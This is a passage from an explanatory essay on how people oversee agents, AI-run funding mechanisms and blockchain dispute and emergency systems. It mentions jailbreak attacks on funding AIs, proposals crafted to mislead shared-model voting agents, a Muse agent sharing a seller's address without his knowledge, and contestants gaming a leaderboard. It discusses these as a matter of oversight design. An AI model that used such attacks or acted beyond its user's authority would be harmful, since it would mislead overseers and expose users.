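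Users can also approve a plan before the work starts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language and is easy to change because the agent hasn't done anything yet. Many users probably reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger. An approved plan can also be ambiguous. "Update the database" could refer to more than one database, so something still has to check the individual actions against what the user meant.

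Some people already supervise AI agents more closely when a mistake would affect others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses automatic approval for all his own coding but reviews each step when the work affects other teams. Teams can set similar rules for finished code with Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, specifying how many people must approve changes to each part of a project and where Claude may approve them.

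### Ten minutes instead of thirty seconds

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and its user spends 30 seconds reviewing each, for a total of 100 minutes. If software sends the user only the riskiest 5% and lets the rest go ahead, the user can spend ten minutes on each of those ten requests in the same total time.

Whether this is safer depends on how many harmful requests reach the user. Let *h* be the share of harmful requests that hurried review catches, *c* the share that careful review catches, and *f* the share that the filter passes on. The old arrangement catches *h* of all harmful requests and the new one catches *f* × *c*, so the change pays if

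c > h / f

If the filter passes 90% of harmful requests on to reviewers, careful review will stop more of them overall than hurried review only if it catches more than 1.11 times the share. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, so careful review would need to catch just over 15%. If it caught 60%, the filter and careful review together would stop 54% of harmful requests, about four times the share the testers caught.

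The filter can make review less safe for a user who is already careful. Someone who catches 95% of harmful requests on their own would catch at most 90% with the filter, because the other 10% never reach them. This supports Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A filter this good seems realistic. The first stage of Anthropic's check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous ones. But Anthropic passes the flagged actions to a slower AI review instead of a person. This reduces false alarms to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. The second stage therefore stops about 89% of the dangerous actions that the first stage flags, and a person would have to beat that rate. An expert with ten minutes might do so. The experiment with 1,053 testers doesn't show whether an expert could, because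 the testers were answering ordinary prompts in the middle of a task.

Careful reviewers would still spend most of their time on harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the agent makes a harmful one about every five days. In that time, the filter sends the user 50 requests, of which 0.9 on average are harmful. That is about one in 56, or 18 times the original concentration, but a perfect reviewer would still approve about 98% of the requests. An employer therefore can't tell from the approval rate whether the reviewer is paying attention. Airport security has the same problem, and some X-ray machines insert images of fake weapons to test screeners. Employers could test reviewers in the same way, using harmless copies of dangerous requests.

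Ten reviews a day might also be enough to cover every irreversible action. Kiro used to ask before 15.8% of actions, so 200 requests a day would mean about 1,270 actions. If 0.8% of them were irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, there would be about ten a day. This is only a rough estimate because the percentages come from different products.

### What Dots and Muse ask before they buy

Personal agents now make similar requests of people who have never written code. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both launched in September 2026, can browse the web, deal with email and shop while their users do something else. Both companies require the user to approve every purchase.

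A dot pays through ChatGPT Wallet, which requires a security check each time, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the payment with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop gets the real one. Wallet was first available to US Pro subscribers, and Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that US Plus subscribers got it on 2 December.

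According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Muse also requires the user to approve each purchase separately, even if they have connected the shop and saved a card. One payment method uses a virtual card limited to the approved purchase, which protects the user's money if something goes wrong at the checkout. The user still has to check the order because, as GeekRadar points out, an order with the right price but the wrong shoe size looks plausible.

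Other permissions last longer. If the user approves, a dot can sign in to a website with a saved password, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Users can set their own rules for what a dot may do, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before the dot acts. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". Actions such as purchases, messages and deletions may need further review.

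Users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any. A second agent, Sentinel, helps ensure that Muse does nothing online without the user's approval, according to Schenck (2026) in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*.

These permissions can still surprise people. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, describes a man who used Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer the seller's address and arranged a pickup, but the seller didn't realise anyone was coming. At the time, it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or he had already authorised this, in which case he evidently didn't understand what he had agreed to. Approval at the checkout misses some of the actions that most need it, such as sharing an address, which can't be undone in the way that a shop may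 refund a mistaken purchase.

### Limits set in advance

Approving every purchase is practical for someone who buys a few things a week, but it would become as tiresome as approving commands if an agent made dozens of small payments a day. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over to agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods.

The earlier formula for expected loss helps to decide which payments a person should still see. Review is worth its cost if

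chance the payment is wrong × chance the reviewer notices × amount × share that can't be recovered > cost of the review

A ten-minute review by someone paid $60 an hour costs $10. If 1% of payments are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those, review pays for itself on payments above about $1,670 when none of the money is recoverable. If a bank can recover 90% of the money, the threshold is ten times higher. An agent that pays from a blockchain wallet should therefore ask for approval of much smaller payments than one that pays by card.

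A spending cap limits the loss on payments that nobody reviews. If a fault goes unnoticed for a week, an agent that can spend $50 a day can lose up to $350, or at most $150 if its permission expires after three days. A list of approved recipients makes mistaken payments easier to recover, because they go to known suppliers rather than strangers.

On a blockchain, the wallet can enforce these limits, much as Safe's guards block forbidden transactions. Safe also offers an add-on that gives another account an allowance of a particular token. The allowance can renew each day or week. But a cap low enough to prevent serious losses will sometimes block a purchase the user wants, and a user who is tired of raising it may set it far too high. Similarly, by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing permissions for commands, and many of these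 permissions were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, provides a standard way to record what a buyer has authorised. Its central element is the *mandate*, a statement with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. If the buyer is present, they sign a cart mandate for particular items at a particular price. If they want the agent to buy something later, such as concert tickets when sales open, they sign an intent mandate with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline.

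Signing a cart mandate is like approving a single action, and signing an intent mandate is like approving a plan. The mandates have the same weaknesses as those approvals, since a buyer can sign either without reading it, and an intent mandate can leave out something important. Suppose a buyer authorises an agent to buy running shoes for up to $120. If the agent pays $150, the signed mandate is good evidence that the agent exceeded its authority. If it buys the wrong size for $110 and the mandate doesn't mention size, the buyer may have a harder time getting the money back.

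## Models that propose and juries that judge in blockchain funding

DAO members can have far more to approve than the owner of a shopping agent, perhaps hundreds of grants at once from shared funds. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, had this problem in its early rounds of retroactive public-goods funding, which pays projects for work that has already proved useful. According to *The Legitimacy Engine*, an essay by a participant in a later funding experiment, many of Optimism's voters stopped checking the projects and chose names they knew from conferences or Twitter.

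The essay doesn't give a count of these voters, but the account is plausible because spending 20 minutes on each of 500 projects would take more than four working weeks. According to the essay, turnout in blockchain funding votes is often under 10%, so a small organised group can decide the result.

### The engine and the steering wheel

In February 2025, Buterin proposed a way to make such decisions with less human attention, which he called "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". People would make a small number of careful judgements, and AI would make the many other decisions with the aim of matching those judgements. Anyone could submit answers to the whole list of questions using any model or method, rather than one official model chosen by the DAO. A human jury would study only a sample of the questions. The mechanism would reward the models whose answers best matched the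 jury's and use their answers for the remaining questions.

Buterin wants models to compete because he expects people to attack a single one. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* quotes his September 2025 prediction that if an AI allocates funding, people will write a jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its instructions) plus "gimme all the money" wherever they can. Applicants could practise on a known model, as scammers could on a wallet's assistant. If models compete, a jailbroken model disagrees with the jury, so its owner loses the reward, and rival owners have a reason to expose the problem.

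This works only if the models fail in different ways and the jury checks the projects where they fail. If most contestants build on the same few language models, one jailbreak could work on many of them. A jury that studies 100 of 10,000 projects at random has only a 1% chance of picking the one project with a hidden jailbreak. It is much more likely to notice a model that overrates a whole category of projects, because the sample will include many of them.

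### How Deep Funding turns comparisons into money

Deep Funding, the main test of the idea, divides money among the open-source software projects that Ethereum relies on. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, describe the design, which works roughly as follows:

1. The organisers draw a graph that links Ethereum to its core projects, and each core project to the other software it uses, called its dependencies.
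2. Contestants' models give each link a weight, which is a share of the credit. The weights of Ethereum's core projects add up to 1, as do the weights of each project's dependencies.
3. Models also estimate each core project's *originality*, the share of the credit due to its own work and not to its dependencies.
4. Jurors see two projects at a time and say which is worth more and by how many times.
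5. The organisers score the models against the jurors' answers and use the best model's weights to divide the money.

For example, suppose the core project go-ethereum has a weight of 0.1 and an originality of 0.8. It would be assigned a tenth of a $350,000 fund, or $35,000. It would keep $28,000 and pass $7,000 on to its dependencies.

The original contest scored models by their squared error on log ratios. If a model gives two projects weights *a* and *b*, and a juror says the first is worth *m* times the second, then

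error = ln m − ln(a / b)

and the model's score is the sum of the squared errors over all comparisons, with lower being better. Suppose a model gives two projects weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and a juror says the first is worth twice the second. The error is ln 2 − ln(0.5/0.3), about 0.18, or 0.033 when squared. If the model had the weights the wrong way round, the squared error would be 1.45, more than 40 times as large.

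When errors are squared and one juror says the first project is worth four times the second while another says the reverse, the best-scoring model gives the two projects equal weights, which neither juror believes is right. Squaring also gives extreme answers a lot of influence. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. A model that put the ratio at ten would have a squared error of about 21 on that answer, as much as on 640 answers that it missed by a factor of 1.2. Yeung and colleagues therefore chose a different measure, the Huber loss, for a later version. It still squares small errors, but large ones count in proportion to their size.

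### What the jurors agreed on

kronosapiens (2025), in *deepfunding jury analysis*, examined 611 judgements that 51 jurors made between December 2024 and March 2025. For 60 pairs of core projects, exactly two jurors had given an answer, and they agreed on the more valuable project 63% of the time. For 28 pairs of dependencies, they agreed 89% of the time. Two people guessing at random would agree half the time.

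These rates give a rough idea of how reliable one juror is. If each juror independently picks the better project with probability *r*, then

chance that two jurors agree = r² + (1 − r)²

Agreement of 63% implies that *r* is about 75%, and agreement of 89% that it is about 94%. A majority vote of three jurors would pick the better of two core projects about 84% of the time. But *The Legitimacy Engine* reports that 64.5% of comparisons in the pilot had only one juror.

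The calculation assumes that one of the projects really is better. If one juror values security and another values ease of use, they may disagree without either making a mistake. A third juror would then only show which view is more common on the jury.

kronosapiens also found that jurors who took longer did not give clearly different answers, and concluded that organisers should encourage more and faster decisions. The data don't support that advice very well. They show how long jurors took and how large a difference they reported, but there was no independent measure of whether an answer was good. The times are also only the gaps between one vote and the next, so they include typing.

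Jurors were worse at saying *how much* more valuable a project was. Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jury's software, found that their median answer was five times, but the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a median ratio of only 1.8. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by Niemerg, explains that jurors had no reference point for a reasonable number. They may also have used "five times" to mean "clearly more", which soon produces inconsistent answers. If A is worth five times B, and B five times C, then A should be worth 25 times C, but a juror who sees only A and C may say five again. A least-squares fit to those three answers makes A worth only 2.9 times B.

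### When the jury sees a model's answer first

Niemerg's software, Verdict, shows jurors an AI-written summary of each project. Beside each comparison, it also shows an AI's choice, with a suggested ratio and a short explanation. Jurors liked the summaries most, and some said they felt able to compare projects they would otherwise have skipped.

The jury is supposed to be the independent standard for the models, but these aids weaken its independence. Niemerg based the suggestions on weights by David Gasquez, a data scientist who had competed in an earlier Deep Funding contest, and told the language model to depart from them less than 10% of the time. Niemerg also used this ranking to set how important each project should sound in the summaries. A juror who follows these aids is partly repeating one contestant's opinion, and the organisers then use the juror's answer to score other contestants.

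For dependencies, Verdict goes further and fills in every weight beforehand, then leaves the project's maintainers to correct the ones they think are wrong. They typically changed four to seven. At least one contestant took advantage of this: in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas used the pre-filled weights as the best available forecast of the jury's answers, expecting that most jurors would probably edit only a few. This was a reasonable bet, because radiologists who saw an AI's rating first often went along with it even when it was wrong.

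The maintainers' corrections could still be valuable. One argued that two dependencies deserved much more weight because of their role in planned Ethereum work that the AI had no information about. Radiologists had a similar advantage when they could see a patient's history. Reviewing a sorted list also made the task manageable, since the earlier version had asked maintainers to compare critical code with trivial formatting tools. Verdict could keep much of this benefit and still get an independent opinion by asking maintainers for their top few dependencies before showing them the AI's weights.

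If models can predict jurors' answers well enough, organisers may wonder whether they need the jurors at all. Gasquez, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, had nine language models make 612 comparisons, which predicted the human answers well. Niemerg had less success when he tried to simulate the ten most active jurors. The simulated jurors tended to pick whichever project came first and to answer "five times" regardless of the projects. Even a perfect simulation would have to be checked against new human answers from time to time, because jurors' opinions and the projects change.

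Those human answers are hard to get. Verdict opened to the public in December 2025, and Buterin shared the announcement, but after about three months only around 50 people had logged in and 20 had finished. The best answers came when an organiser sat down with a maintainer or called them. Niemerg recommends that every project supply at least one evaluator before it can receive money. That would bring in people who know the software well, but they would also have a financial interest in the result.

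### From a contest to a market

The organisers have since moved from a contest to a prediction market, in which traders buy and sell shares in each project. When the jury's weights come out, each share pays according to its project's weight. Until then, the share's price is the market's estimate of that weight. Traders can limit their bets to the projects they know, whereas contestants had to submit a weight for every project.

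The organisers tried both methods in late 2025, using about 700 comparisons of 45 projects. Thirty entries competed to predict the jury's judgements, and the organisers divided the money according to the winning model's weights. In the market, traders staked over $10,000. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The profits suggest that some models could predict the jurors' judgements better than the market's prices did, but they don't show whether the jurors valued the projects well.

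*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a status update from the organisers, describes how they are using the market to distribute $350,000 through Gitcoin, an organisation that funds open-source software. People and models make different parts of the decision:

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Which new projects qualify | The earlier contest's winning model chose 80 of 201, and organisers removed those that were inactive or were apps, leaving 53 |
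| Which other projects take part | Organisers carried over 44 from the trial and added Deep Funding's own project |
| How much each project gets | Market prices |
| Which jurors' answers count | A committee of three people, who look for well-argued answers |

Gitcoin's rules also let evaluators overrule the market if they suspect manipulation or if prices are swinging widely. In the terms used earlier, the evaluators are on the loop, and nobody is in the loop for an individual grant.

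Trades totalled only $1,500 when the organisers wrote the update. The organisers acknowledge that prices barely move if they put too much of their own money into the market to support trading, and swing wildly if they put in too little. If few people trade, prices may stay close to where they started. The winning model set those starting prices, so it could determine most of the allocation, even though Buterin's design was meant to avoid relying on one model.

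### A perfect score for a useless forecast

Gitcoin's round also has a contest for model builders, with a public leaderboard. On 3 June 2026, the organisers released the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 projects. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a contestant called Achankun describes copying those weights and giving the other 48 projects almost no weight. Achankun's error, which was 0.2555 after months of modelling, fell to practically zero, and the entry rose to the top of the leaderboard. Achankun concluded that "the best model is the jury itself".

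Another contestant, wizofoz09, copied the same 50 weights but seriously tried to estimate the other 48. That entry's error was also practically zero, so nobody could tell from the public score whether an allocation was sensible or would leave almost half of the projects with no money.

The damage was limited because the final ranking also uses answers that the organisers have held back, and the market sets the payments. But the case shows why the sample needs to stay secret. Once contestants know which answers count, they can do well on those and ignore the rest. Yeung and colleagues compare traders to students who have to study every topic because they don't know what will be in the exam.

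### Who decided what the number measures

Kannan, the founder of the blockchain company EigenLayer, answered Buterin's warning in September 2025 by saying that developers would fix jailbreaks fairly quickly. He thought the harder problem was that the question of what to fund often has no objective answer, even in hindsight. Deep Funding's traders are predicting the opinions of a few dozen people rather than an objective outcome such as an election result.

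*The Legitimacy Engine* goes further and argues that every funding formula contains a political choice, because choosing what to measure requires deciding what matters. One of its examples is weak. The paper claims that Deep Funding's originality score favors novelty over maintenance, but the score measures how much of a project's value comes from its own work, so an old and carefully maintained project can score highly.

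Deep Funding's own records contain better examples. Anas tried to predict jurors' weights from how many projects depend on each piece of software and found a slightly negative correlation. Jurors gave the most weight to Ethereum's specifications and to the programs that run the network, which few other projects use as components. They gave only moderate weight to some widely used cryptographic libraries. One could reasonably fund either kind of project first, and more data about the code would not settle the choice.

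The organisers also had to choose how unequal the grants should be. They considered asking jurors only which project was better, but kept asking how many times better to avoid spreading the money too evenly. In their update, they welcome the top project getting about 100 times as much as the bottom one. Since jurors tend to exaggerate differences, this apparently technical choice could move a lot of money. Whoever picks the jurors has similar power over the grants, and *The Legitimacy Engine* argues that Deep Funding's way of finding them, by nomination, invitation or application, favours insiders.

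The essay proposes that AI measure the consequences of different choices and that people decide between them. In its plan, 30 to 50 randomly selected members would meet to agree on principles, such as how much to favour maintenance over new work, and models would then apply those principles to individual projects. This would make the political choice visible, but somebody would still have to turn "favour maintenance" into numbers, and two models could do that very differently.

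Buterin has been fairly positive about Deep Funding. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* reports that he thought it used AI in a way that preserved human agency. But he also thought it assumed too much agreement, since a community must first be willing to put its money into one shared mechanism.

### An agent that votes for its owner

In February 2026, Buterin proposed a different solution to the attention problem, in which each DAO member has a personal AI agent that votes for them. The agent would learn its owner's preferences from what they had written, said and done. It would vote on most matters by itself, but ask its owner when a matter seemed important and it was unsure how they would vote.

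This avoids having a jury decide what everyone should value, because each agent is meant to match only its owner's views. But like Claude Code's automatic check, the agent may be overconfident about what its owner wants, especially with new kinds of proposals, where the owner's past opinions are a poor guide.

Mistakes that many agents share are more dangerous than individual ones. Suppose 550 of 1,000 members support a proposal, and each agent has a one in ten chance of voting the wrong way. On average, 55 supporters' agents vote against it and 45 opponents' agents vote for it, so it still passes with 540 votes. Now suppose the agents all run on one model, which misreads the proposal in a way that makes a tenth of supporters' agents vote the wrong way but doesn't affect opponents' agents. The proposal then gets 495 votes and fails. A dishonest member could write a proposal to cause this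 misreading, so personal agents that share a model have the same weakness as a single model in charge of the money.

BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* objects to delegating votes to a machine at all, arguing that members should express their values directly and not have an AI interpret them. BeTrueCore is promoting its own voting system, which it hasn't built yet, but the objection deserves an answer. People sometimes change their minds when they study a proposal, and an agent that predicts their vote from old opinions would miss the change. Using the agent could also make them less likely to change their minds, since they may never read the proposal.

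The objection is strongest for votes that members would otherwise have studied. For other votes, members would often have not voted at all or chosen a familiar name, as in Optimism's early rounds. *The Legitimacy Engine* describes a hypothetical compromise in which a member called Maria has her agent assess 847 funding applications overnight. In the morning, she reviews its top 20 recommendations and overrules two. Maria probably gives each of those 20 more thought than she could have if she had reviewed all 847, but she won't notice a good project that her agent ranked 400th.

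### What is left for people to judge

The 98 projects in Gitcoin's round make 4,753 possible pairs. At the time of the status update, jurors had made about 200 comparisons, so they had judged at most about 4% of the pairs, and models and traders had to infer the rest.

A small sample can still provide a lot of human judgement if jurors know things the models don't and answer independently. The maintainer who knew about planned work on Ethereum had such knowledge, but Verdict makes it harder for jurors to answer independently. In *Deep Funding*, Gasquez describes the human work as shifting from designing decision procedures to specifying what a good allocation looks like and collecting good data. He also suggests using several sets of weights from different groups, which would at least avoid averaging opposing values into a compromise that reflects nobody's views.

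The software also didn't show jurors how their answers would affect the result. After the organisers combined everyone's comparisons, including the one that rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, Solidity's share came to about a quarter of the funding. Niemerg points out that nobody knows whether that juror intended this. A list of 98 grants is short enough for a person to check for obviously absurd amounts before the money goes out. But anyone with the power to change the list would become the kind of central committee that Deep Funding was designed to replace.

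## Delays, disputes and emergency stops on blockchains

Gitcoin's evaluators can overrule the prediction market, but if they do nothing, grants follow its prices. Many blockchain systems handle upgrades, bets and loans the same way, with software that goes ahead by default unless people object or stop it. These people are on the loop, so they need enough time to notice a problem and enough power to act on it.

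### Timelocks, circuit breakers and emergency councils

A *timelock* is a compulsory delay between the approval of a blockchain action and its execution. If a DAO votes to change its contracts, the change remains publicly visible, often for two days or more, before anyone can carry it out. Users who dislike the change can withdraw their money in the meantime, and some systems let a named group cancel it. That group can block a hostile change, but also one that most members want.

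The delay helps only if somebody spots the problem. In 2021, members of Compound, a lending service, approved an update with a bug that overpaid some users by tens of millions of dollars. Nobody noticed the bug during the full waiting period. The developers couldn't stop the overpayments quickly because the repair had to go through the same process, which took about a week.

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts or slows a contract when some measurement crosses a limit, such as withdrawals of more than 5% of a fund in an hour. The contract checks the limit before each payment, so nobody has to be watching. If the breaker caps withdrawals, then

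largest loss = amount allowed per hour × hours until people stop the theft

If a $200 million fund limits withdrawals to 5% an hour, a thief could take $10 million an hour, so the fund would lose at most $60 million if its team took six hours to respond. Without the limit, a thief might take everything in one transaction. But a large investor could use up the allowance every hour and prevent everyone else from withdrawing, while paying little more than transaction fees.

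An *emergency council* is a small group that can pause contracts, freeze funds or replace code without a vote. It can deal with situations that no rule covers, but its members first have to contact one another and agree. Its powers are also the most dangerous if misused, because a council that can move stolen funds without the thief's signature can probably move any user's funds the same way.

### How Polymarket settles a bet

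Traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens. A smart contract can't read the news, so it needs an *oracle*, a service that brings outside facts onto the blockchain. For most questions, Polymarket uses an oracle called UMA, which accepts an answer unless someone objects. The documentation from Polymarket gives these steps:

1. A proposer submits an outcome and posts a bond, usually $750.
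2. Anyone can dispute the outcome within two hours by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market pays out.
3. A dispute starts a new round, with a fresh proposal and another chance to object.
4. If someone disputes the new proposal too, people submit evidence on UMA's Discord server for 24 to 48 hours.
5. Holders of UMA's token vote over about 48 hours, with more tokens giving them more votes.

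A disputed market takes four to six days in total to resolve, but few markets are disputed. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, counted 558 disputes among 140,582 events up to October 2025, or 0.4%. The process therefore uses very little human attention, but the lack of a dispute suggests that an answer is right only if somebody checked it. In a small market, a wrong answer might go through because nobody did.

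The bond discourages careless proposals but hardly deters a trader with a large bet. Suppose a trader would gain $100,000 from a different outcome and has to dispute twice, risking $1,500. Disputing is worthwhile if

chance of success > 1,500 ÷ (100,000 + 1,500)

which is about 1.5%. Traders with weak cases therefore have good reason to force a vote, and the result then depends on how well the token holders judge it.

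### The Ukraine minerals vote

In March 2025, traders on Polymarket had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although there was no official agreement. The market resolved as "yes", and many users suspected manipulation. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, someone challenged the result, but a large holder of UMA tokens cast enough "yes" votes to sway the outcome. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to give refunds.

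The challenge brought in human judges, as the design intended, but one of them had far more votes than the others. If a holder casts a share *w* of all votes, their side wins when it also has more than this share of the remaining votes:

(0.5 − w) ÷ (1 − w)

A holder with 25% of the votes needs a third of the remaining votes to reach half of the total, and a holder with 40% needs only a sixth.

UMA's incentives can add to this advantage. Voters in the minority lose a small part of their staked tokens, which is meant to encourage honest voting. But a voter who expects a large holder to win is safer voting with that holder, whatever the evidence. Horst Eidenmüller and Anna-Sophie Hochgürtel titled their critique of such systems "Guessing Is Not Judging", according to Oxford Faculty of Law's *New blog post co-authored by Horst Eidenmüller examines blockchain-based dispute-resolution mechanisms*.

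Votes are concentrated in other disputes too. The Defiant (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from May 2026, which found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputed markets. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. A single voter with few tokens may not have changed the outcome, but anonymous wallets make such conflicts easy to hide, so the true share could be higher.

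Even disinterested voters can struggle with a badly worded question. In June 2026, a $345 million market required a "permanent" end to hostilities between the United States and Iran, but the two countries had announced only an interim agreement. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, reported that nine holders controlled half the votes that would decide what "permanent" meant. In July, a lawsuit alleged that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation, according to Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*.

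### Fewer proposers, but the same voters

UMA's token holders voted in August 2025 to restrict who may propose outcomes, as The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reported. Polymarket Guide's *Why the Changes Were Made* lists the Ukraine market among the controversies that led to the change. Polymarket now chooses which markets limit proposals to an approved list of proposers, but anyone can still dispute a proposed outcome.

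UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that in the first month of its list of approved proposers, wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% from the month before. The list may not explain the whole drop, because the markets in those two months may have differed in difficulty. The standard for joining is also lower than it looks, because proposers need at least 95% accuracy over six months but only five proposals. Someone who is right 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of getting all five right and qualifying.

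The Defiant counted more than 1,150 disputed markets partway through 2026, already more than in all of 2025. Polymarket's growth may explain much of the increase. But restricting proposers could not have fixed the Ukraine case, because token holders voted to uphold the result.

Polymarket's newer contracts give more power to named operators. In a July audit of UMA's connection to these contracts, OpenZeppelin (2026) found that a trusted resolver has to settle each result before it becomes final. Polymarket's administrator or an arbitrator can also resolve a market directly, which helps if the usual process gets stuck. But traders have to trust these operators, and the contracts don't limit how long a market can stay unresolved.

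Data alone can settle some bets, without a vote or an operator's opinion. For markets on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise, Polymarket compares average prices from a data service called Chainlink at the start and end of the period. The same data always give the same result, so no one has to interpret them, though the data could still be wrong.

### AI in the early rounds

In his 2024 essay on crypto and AI, Buterin suggested that AIs could take part in the early rounds of a dispute. People would decide only the few cases in which both sides kept objecting and had committed large sums. Anyone with money at stake could appeal, even if the AI had high confidence in its answer. Amazon's Kiro, by contrast, brings in a person when its reviewing model has low confidence.

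Such appeals would be useful because models are poor at predicting which cases will be disputed. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of a set of markets, half of which had been disputed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified 57% of the markets correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Models did much better at answering questions already in dispute. The researchers gave five models 259 disputed markets and told them to search only for information from before the vote. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's final result in 232 cases, or 90%, while the weakest model matched 71%. But UMA's result may be wrong. A model that said Ukraine had not agreed to a minerals deal would be marked wrong because UMA decided that it had. The models may also have found later articles that revealed the result. Newer models would probably match UMA more often, but that wouldn't show whether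 they judge better than its voters.

UMA has tested its own AI proposer, the Optimistic Truth Bot. UMA (2025) explains that the bot gets prices and sports scores directly from data services and searches the web for other answers. It posts its recommendations publicly but puts no money behind them, and in July 2025 it still ran only after a person had proposed an answer. At launch, UMA (2025) reported that the bot was more than 90% accurate, though people now need 95% accuracy to join the list of approved proposers.

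One of the bot's safeguards rejects an answer if the market price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite one. This can catch a faulty data feed, but in the Ukraine market it would have rejected a correct "no" once the price of "yes" had risen towards 100%.

Putting AI in the early rounds also leaves the final vote open to the same abuse. A large token holder who loses in those rounds can keep appealing until the case reaches the token holders. If the AIs earn money by matching the final verdict, their most profitable answer is the one the largest holders seem likely to choose. Buterin's design could save people much work, but it needs a trustworthy final vote.

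### Freezing the money stolen from Cetus

On 22 May 2025, a thief exploited faulty arithmetic in the contracts of Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, and took about $223 million. Sui's *validators*, who run the computers that check and record its transactions, then changed a configuration file so that their machines would reject the thief's transactions. According to Blockworks, the validators coordinated this with the Sui Foundation, without a vote. Jakobson reports in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that the freeze trapped $162 million, or 73% of the total, because the thief had not exchanged that money in time.

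Sui's validators voted from 27 to 29 May on whether to take back the money stolen from Cetus, with 90.9% of the stake in favour. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) describes an upgrade that allowed a chosen address to act as the thief in two specified transactions, one for each frozen account. The money went to a wallet that needs four of six signatures. Cetus, the foundation and the audit firm OtterSec held two keys each, so none of them could pay it out alone.

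The objection is that a blockchain is supposed to process any valid transaction, whoever sends it. If validators can agree to ignore a thief's transactions, a government could press them to ignore a dissident's. This power is easier to use again now that validators have used it and have a tool ready, though defenders can fairly reply that enough validators acting together always had it and that the freeze only made it visible. Jakobson compares the vote with the one that followed the 2016 theft from The DAO, an early investment fund on Ethereum, when restoring the stolen money split the community.

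### Arbitrum's Security Council

In April 2026, a thief took $292 million from Kelp DAO, a blockchain finance project. Part of the money was on Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, and Arbitrum's Security Council froze 30,766 ether. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) valued the frozen ether at $71.1 million, about 24% of the amount stolen.

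Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council moved a thief's ether to a frozen address. The council replaced a contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could send a transaction in another account's name. It used this version to move the ether, then restored the original contract. Only a decision by Arbitrum's wider governance can release the ether.

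Members who replied to the announcement were mostly grateful but worried about the precedent. Robby Greenfield pointed out that nine of the council's 12 members can replace core contracts instantly, and called the scope of their power "effectively unlimited". Others asked for published rules on when the council may act and whether authorities can ask it to. One member thought the council had worked within a narrow scope, but the council chose that scope itself and could have used the same nine signatures to move someone else's money.

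They are also a target for thieves, who could try to trick them as others tricked Bybit's signers. A whole network relies on the contracts they can change. They checked this transaction before signing it, but other people had prepared it.

Greenfield wrote that the council froze the funds "within hours", which seems too short. Arbitrum's post dates the freeze to 11:26 pm New York time on 21 April, but The Block reported it just after midnight on the 21st, so it must have happened on the evening of the 20th. The theft took place over the preceding weekend, so the council acted about one to three days later. Another member had suggested that a response that took days would be a reason to reconsider how the council works or how Arbitrum detects thefts.

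### When there is time to object

A delay works well while the system still holds the money. Polymarket's traders can't collect until a result is final, so a six-day dispute makes them wait, but the money stays in the system. A timelock can likewise protect users from a harmful upgrade. It would not have stopped the Cetus thief, who used a flaw in the existing contracts and needed no upgrade.

After money has been stolen, people can freeze it only if the thief is slow to move it. The freezes on Sui and Arbitrum worked because some of the money was still within reach, and a two-day vote *before* the Sui freeze would have given the thief two more days to move it. At Binance, most of the money left in about twenty minutes, too little time for most councils to meet and agree. If a flawed contract pays out everything in one transaction, only a rule that runs as part of that transaction can stop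 the payment.

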